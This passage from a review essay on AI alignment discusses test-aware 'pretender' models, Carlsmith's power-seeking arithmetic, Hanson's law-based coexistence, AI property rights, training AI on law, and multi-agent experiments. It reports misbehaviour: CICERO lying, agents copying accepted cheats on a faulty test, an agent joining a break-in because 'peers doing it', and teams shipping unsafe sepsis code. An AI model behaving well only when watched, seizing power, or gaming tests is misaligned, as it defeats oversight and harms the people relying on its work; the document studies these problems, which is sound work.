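A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. The students whose numbered badges would reveal their gifts to everyone felt more observed than the anonymous students, but gave no more. However, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of a model's motives if the model knows what the test is for.

Suppose a model is either sincere and always follows the rules, or a pretender that breaks them whenever it does not suspect a test. If a pretender suspects half the tests, its chance of passing ten in a row is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), so ten passes are strong evidence of sincerity. That chance rises to about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) if it suspects 19 tests out of 20, which makes ten passes weak evidence.

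A real pretender might be even harder to catch, because it could misbehave only once, when the gain was large. A short test may also miss a gradual change, such as the one in the New York diplomats' parking habits.

### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

An AI may not need human motives to be safe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI with such drives to take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless.

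Carlsmith uses "human-like" in an unusual sense, to describe motives built from human concepts. An AI that wanted only to make paper clips would have a human-like motive in this sense, as long as it meant the same thing by "paper clip" as people do. He thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be strange even by this standard, but he disputes that strange motives must lead to disaster.

He accepts that slightly wrong values can be disastrous in a system that pursues them without limit. Suppose people need both health and freedom, and a world's value is the resources devoted to health multiplied by the resources devoted to freedom. With 100 units divided equally, the value is 50 × 50 = 2,500. If an AI that cares only about health can shift 10 units from freedom to health, the value falls by 4 per cent, to 60 × 40 = 2,400. If it can shift all 50, the value falls to 100 × 0 = 0.

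Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for this danger also imply that even small differences between people's values would matter if someone pursued their own to the extreme. A kind person with unlimited power might still create a world that many others would hate. So human-like motives would not be enough to make an AI safe if it could reshape the world as it pleased.

Carlsmith would prefer an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its refusal would work like an honest person's refusal to lie. Such a person checks whether what she is about to say is a lie, and if it is, she doesn't say it. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so she might refuse to tell one lie today even if she expected this to lead her to tell five later.

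Rules of this kind can probably tolerate some error. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every case the AI's trainers have checked but differs in some others. The difference would do no harm if none of those other cases were dangerous. Two honest people may also disagree about odd cases, such as whether a bluff in a card game is a lie, and still be equally trustworthy as accountants.

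An AI's decision whether to seize power, on his account, depends on four things: how much it wants the power (A), how much it dislikes the means of getting it (I), how bad it would find a failed attempt (F), and how satisfied it is with the best alternative (S). If its chance of success is p, one simple way to combine them is to say that it makes the attempt when

p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S.

If A = 100, F = 20, I = 30 and S = 5, a 10% chance of success makes the left side 10 − 18 − 30 = −38, so the AI does not try. With a 99% chance, the left side is 99 − 0.2 − 30 = 68.8, and the same AI seizes power. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what AI systems can do as well as shape their motivations, especially while the systems are only moderately capable.

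He also describes how the rules could fail. An AI that must not lie may find a way to seize power without lying. Batson's students did something similar on a small scale when they tossed a coin and still gave themselves the better task. If a rule is absolute, the AI might do nothing useful in order to avoid the slightest risk of breaking it.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that people keep rules mainly because their self-image depends on it. An AI trained to achieve results would have no such self-image, and might treat the rules as obstacles. This objection is close to Byrnes's view and is the most serious difficulty for the proposal, because an AI that does valuable work will often have to pursue distant goals with determination.

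Carlsmith's main evidence on the other side is that the good behaviour of existing models carries over fairly well to situations unlike their training. That is encouraging, though it is weaker evidence about situations in which a model could seize power. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in machines cleverer than we are. He hopes that moderately capable AIs will follow instructions well enough to help researchers find something better.

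### Whose wishes should an AI serve?

An AI that serves human interests has to find out what those interests are. The evidence on human behaviour creates a difficulty for each of the obvious ways to do this:

| What the AI tries to serve | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What people choose | Choices depend on who is watching and what excuses are available |
| What people say they want | People may say what makes them look good |
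| What people would want if they knew more and thought longer | Nobody can check the answer, and people may not converge on one |
| What a vote or another fair procedure selects | Voters may disregard outsiders |

Choices can be misleading. Most of List's dictators gave money when they could only give, but few did when they could also take. An AI might conclude that most people want to share with strangers, or that they don't, depending on which game it had watched. Similarly, an AI that learned from dictators who chose not to see how their decision affected the recipient might decide to hide unwelcome facts from its users, many of whom would object if they knew.

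For this reason, some researchers want an AI to serve the wishes people would have on reflection. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that it should work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Dearnaley finds this too vague to serve as the main definition of human values and prefers to start from what evolutionary psychology can discover about them. But he returns to something like it for cases such as the love of sugar, which helped our ancestors but now makes many people ill, so an AI that simply gave people what they craved would not serve them well.

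Some moral attitudes may resemble the love of sugar. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that we should distrust a value if natural selection explains why we have it and has no tendency to track moral truth. They compare this to learning that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. The preference for one's own group, which the experiment in Papua New Guinea found even in one-shot exchanges, is an obvious candidate for debunking. An AI that learned its values from people would probably learn this preference too.

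These arguments are very controversial. If selection discredits favouritism, it may equally discredit compassion, which would leave nothing for an AI to serve. Dale and Saad reply that even an unsound argument matters if it could persuade an AI to abandon the values its makers gave it. They favour a parliamentary approach to deal with uncertainty about which moral view is right.

An AI that serves people's wishes can also change those wishes. Dai warns that a system searching for what pleases us most might find things that exploit our weaknesses, such as games far more addictive than any we have now, or moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. It could do this while sincerely trying to help. Other people might also use AIs to manipulate us on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily measure whether someone has changed their mind, while the difference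 between manipulating and informing a person is hard to define.

How much this matters depends on what the AI can do. Dale and Saad see nothing obviously wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, as long as it can significantly affect only the owner. But they don't think any one person's preferences should guide a system that could shape the whole future of humanity.

The evidence about human power matters for an AI that serves human interests. Even Leopold depended on his hired gunmen, who could have deserted or demanded more pay. A ruler whose obedient AI systems did the work of soldiers, police officers and tax collectors would need almost nobody's cooperation. Even if the AI had no ambitions of its own and did exactly what he wanted, his subjects would still depend entirely on his character.

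## Relying on laws and sanctions instead of values

People in large cities live fairly safely among strangers whose character they don't know. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live with advanced AI in much the same way. Since 2009 he has argued that people worry too much about what AIs will value and too little about whether people and AIs will accept the same laws.

He compares the future to retiring abroad. A retiree no longer needs anyone to want his skills, so he looks for a country where prices are low and nobody will rob him. It hardly matters whether the locals share his values. If very capable AIs respected property rights, people could live off their savings even if they found the world bewildering.

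In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. Each side only has to understand the other's language and know what behaviour to expect. Shared tastes can cause trouble. If everyone wants a house by the sea, the rich outbid the poor, but rich neighbours who prefer mountains don't compete for the coast. Hanson accepts that war and theft are real dangers. To reduce them, he wants people and AIs to live intermingled and settle disputes with each other through the same institutions each group uses internally, so that an AI that weakened those institutions would also weaken its own protection.

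The parking records of diplomats in New York support part of this argument. Nearly all the diplomats obeyed the parking rules once the city could take away their plates, without having to change their values first. But when students could fine one another, fines raised contributions in Boston and not in Muscat. The students had no enforcer more powerful than themselves, as the diplomats did in the city government. A shared law therefore seems to need either an enforcer stronger than the people it governs or enforcers who already share some norms. Hanson's critics doubt that people living alongside advanced AI could count on either.

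### If AIs hold most of the power

In a January 2024 essay, Carlsmith objects that Hanson takes too much for granted, because the laws that now protect people from murder and violent overthrow may not restrain AIs that hold most of the means to use force.

He makes the point in passing, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. An agent that only weighs gains and losses will break a law when

G > p × F,

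where G is what it gains, F is the penalty and p is the chance of actually suffering that penalty. Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 100 and the authorities catch and punish one offender in five. The expected penalty is 20, so the agent obeys. If it later becomes strong enough to escape punishment nine times out of ten even when caught, p falls to 2 per cent and the expected penalty to 2. It now breaks the law, although neither the law nor its values have changed.

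Leopold II behaved much like this agent. He showed restraint in Belgium, where parliament could stop him, but not in the Congo, where nobody could. Some diplomats parked legally despite their immunity because of norms they had brought from home, but Hanson's proposal is meant to work without relying on such norms.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even AIs strong enough to rob people would have a reason not to. If a coalition of AIs seized human property, every AI would have to wonder whether it was next, and others would stop working and investing. His example is Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of wealth outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could combine to take it, but they don't.

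This reply fails if the robbers see a difference between themselves and their victims that makes them feel safe. Leopold's plunder of the Congo did not make property owners in Belgium fear the same treatment. AIs might likewise think that robbing humans poses no threat to other AIs. But they may not see themselves as one group. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. Another commenter answers that the result could be just as bad for humans even if AIs never formed a single alliance.

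Salib and Goldstein (2026) think current law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely. They describe the two sides as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other, though both would be better off at peace. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that threatening AIs with legal penalties would not resolve this dilemma, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to fear from a court. In the formula above, F is how much worse off punishment would leave the AI than it would otherwise be, so here F is close to zero.

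Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs some of the rights companies have, including the rights to make contracts and own property. An AI with property and profitable contracts would have something to lose. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs with legal rights could bargain openly for what they wanted, so they would have less reason to hide their goals.

Human experience gives this idea some support. The diplomats cared about losing their plates, and sanctions in cooperation games work better among people who will keep dealing with each other. But rights only increase what an AI could lose, and don't make it easier to take those things away from an AI that is stronger than the courts. Trade also doesn't protect people who have nothing left to sell. Hanson himself mentions that most horses could no longer earn their keep when cars arrived. He expects people to fare better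 because they can save and own property, but that again assumes somebody will protect their property.

### Who would enforce the law?

Byrnes, who traces much of human morality to Approval Reward, has a different objection. He thinks human institutions work only because most of the people who run them want to follow norms.

Byrnes suggests trying to design a government on the assumption that everyone is a potential thief. A household that buys a burglar alarm would have to ask whether the installer plans to rob it, and whether the people vouching for him are in on the plan. Somebody has to count the votes, guard the weapons and write the software that collects taxes, and any of them might take a bribe. Byrnes says that no society has ever had rules that could work under these conditions. Adopting a good constitution doesn't quickly make a corrupt country as well governed as Switzerland.

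Suppose that punishing a crime takes an honest police officer, an honest prosecutor and an honest judge. If 99 per cent of officials are honest, all three will be honest in about 97 per cent of cases (0.99³). If only half are, the figure is 12.5 per cent (0.5³), and the officials who should catch the corrupt ones are just as likely to be corrupt. Byrnes expects that none of the advanced AIs he has in mind will care about norms for their own sake unless developers find a way to make them. Laws enforced by such AIs would protect people only while doing so served the enforcers' interests.

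Much of the human evidence supports him. After Hurricane Hugo, some police officers on St Croix joined the looters. In Alam and Rai's study, paid punishers fined fair decisions more often than unpaid punishers did. When police went on strike, the great majority of citizens still robbed nobody, so the police had never had to restrain everyone at once.

However, institutions may need less goodwill than Byrnes's estimate of 99 per cent suggests. Many countries have widespread petty corruption without falling apart, so institutions can evidently tolerate much minor dishonesty if enough people resist the serious kind. They do not always need reliable officials either. The Turkana punish deserters as a community, without a state, though this still depends on ordinary members being willing to take part.

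Byrnes allows that superintelligent AIs might invent self-enforcing rules, for instance by merging into a jointly designed successor. People could not join such an arrangement. The AIs would then have a reliable peace among themselves and no need for the laws that protect people, which is the outcome Hanson hoped to prevent by having everyone share the same institutions.

### Training AI to value the law

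If nobody can be sure of forcing an AI to obey the law, developers could try to make it want to. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) compares law, as it is usually viewed, to an umpire who calls fouls. He thinks law should also act as a coach, by providing worked examples from which an AI learns how to behave.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a hotel. The assistant would learn from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to put the user's interests first, even if another hotel paid the assistant's developer a higher commission. It would learn from criminal law not to blackmail the hotel's owner into a discount, even if the user wouldn't mind. It can learn this even though no court could currently convict it or hold it to a legal agent's duties. Boeglin's proposal is therefore broader than obedience to the law. He says the fullest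 defence of the narrower idea, that AI should be trained to follow legal rules, came from Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues in 2025.

Deterrence gives an agent that wants to break a rule a reason not to, but it works only while somebody can detect and punish the offence. A trained value is supposed to work like an internalised norm. If the training succeeded, the AI would obey the law even when nobody could detect a violation, and would still obey it after becoming too powerful to punish. The closest human example is the Bavarian church members who paid their tax in full without any threat of an audit. Only about a fifth of members did this, so decades of living under the law had not produced this attitude in most of them.

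Penalties can still play a part during training. Boeglin discusses CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. Meta trained it to be honest, but it broke agreements and lied on the way to winning. He suggests it might have stayed honest if it had received no reward for winning by deception.

He also suggests that developers could learn from the different penalties courts use. Suppose an AI gains 10 points by cheating and its trainers notice half the time. If they only take back the gain, as a court does when it orders someone to give up ill-gotten profits, cheating still earns 5 points on average. To make cheating lose points on average, they need a penalty that resembles punitive damages and leaves the AI, each time they catch it, with over 10 points fewer than if it hadn't cheated.

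Trainers can penalise only the cheating they notice, so they may end up with an AI like Byrnes's robot, which only looks obedient. Law gives developers a detailed account of what to teach, but it doesn't ensure that the AI has learned to value the rules themselves.

Laws can also be incomplete or bad. Boeglin notes that hate speech is generally legal in the United States, so a developer who wants an AI to avoid it must add its own rule. The problem is more serious when a ruler makes the laws. An AI that valued obedience to Leopold's decrees in the Congo above all else would have helped him carry them out. Boeglin's argument that law deserves obedience because the public has accepted it is strongest in a democracy.

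### Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where they can check one another or encourage one another to misbehave. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studied whether a group of agents could keep up a duty to people that required giving up resources. He set up an imaginary economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, each run by an AI agent with a short list of written principles. Barley farms had to trade with hops farms to make beer. Each agent then decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in taking over other farms.

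In every round, 40 farms closed and other farms took them over. The biggest investors were the most likely to take over a farm, and each new farm inherited the principles of the one that took it over. An agent that sent half its beer to humans could invest only half as much as an equally productive agent that sent none, so generosity tended to die out. Agents also revised their principles after each round, and in a quarter of cases one principle was replaced with a new one based only on recent events.

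Chassang ran the economy ten times with each of four sets of starting principles, for 100 rounds each time. Under all four sets, agents were supposed to send at least half their beer to humans, though the last set allowed 30 per cent if the trading partner made no commitment to share.

| Rule about trading partners | Share of all beer sent to humans | Amount sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
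| None | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who do not commit to sharing | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The same, but relaxed when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, agents that had started with any of the first three sets were sending only about 6 per cent of their beer to humans. Few had become openly selfish. Most of their commitments had become weaker or more conditional, or had been replaced by notes about which seeds grew best.

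A simplified version of Chassang's mathematical model shows why strict enforcement is fragile. Suppose a share u of farms are selfish and the rest are enforcers, who send half their beer to humans and refuse to trade with selfish farms. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and invests everything, while an enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests half. Enforcers grow faster only if

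½ × (1 − u) > u, or u < ⅓.

Once more than a third of the farms were selfish, strict enforcers shrank. The most successful principles delayed this by relaxing the trading rule when average sharing fell below 40 per cent. All the enforcement also relied on agents reading one another's principles before trading, and real AI agents could not easily verify those principles.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how one agent's cheating affects others. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to write code specially to pass the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In most experiments, the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

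Seven per cent of these agents cheated when they worked alone. The rate was 94 per cent among those who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4 per cent among those who could see only honest work. Results for other models varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

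Agents in a group can also do harm without anyone setting a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would still be $1,445.

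A single agent usually put more weight on catching sepsis than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, though with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap.

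Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, though the gain varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy and raised the share by 32 points. The same combination also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

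### Do the agents behave like people?

The spread of cheating looks like conditional cooperation. Chassang cites a real attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent called the break-in unethical and refused to join.

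However, conditional cooperators lose money if they keep giving while others free ride. The other agents lost nothing when a teammate cheated, because each worked on its own copy of the problem. A closer human comparison is someone who litters because the street is already dirty.

Good examples encourage conditional cooperators, but they made some of the agents less honest. When Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The agents who cheated seem to have learned from their teammates that honest work would fail. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. Much of the copying may therefore have been agents reusing a method that worked, with little influence from what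 others thought acceptable.

A human group also contains different types of people, so a few stubbornly honest members can keep refusing to cheat when others start. Eighty-four copies of one model are more like one person facing the same choice 84 times. If the model has a weakness, nearly all the copies may end up cheating, as those of GPT-5.6 Luna did, but cheating won't spread among copies of a model that is as steady as Claude Opus 5.5 was in this test.

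The safety lead resembles a public official more than a punisher, because the lead had a duty and the power to fix problems but could not fine anyone. Chassang's agents refused to trade with selfish partners, which worked by slowing the growth of those partners' farms and did not depend on scaring those partners into sharing. None of the three studies therefore tested whether the threat of a penalty would deter an AI agent in the way that the threat of losing their licence plates deterred the diplomats.

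They do bear on Byrnes's question about who would enforce the rules. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that readily cheated when it saw others do it. People can be similarly inconsistent. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, free riders fined others. An enforcer may not need to follow a rule to enforce it, at least when it gains nothing by ignoring violations. Unlike a corrupt judge, the reviewer had no stake in its decisions.
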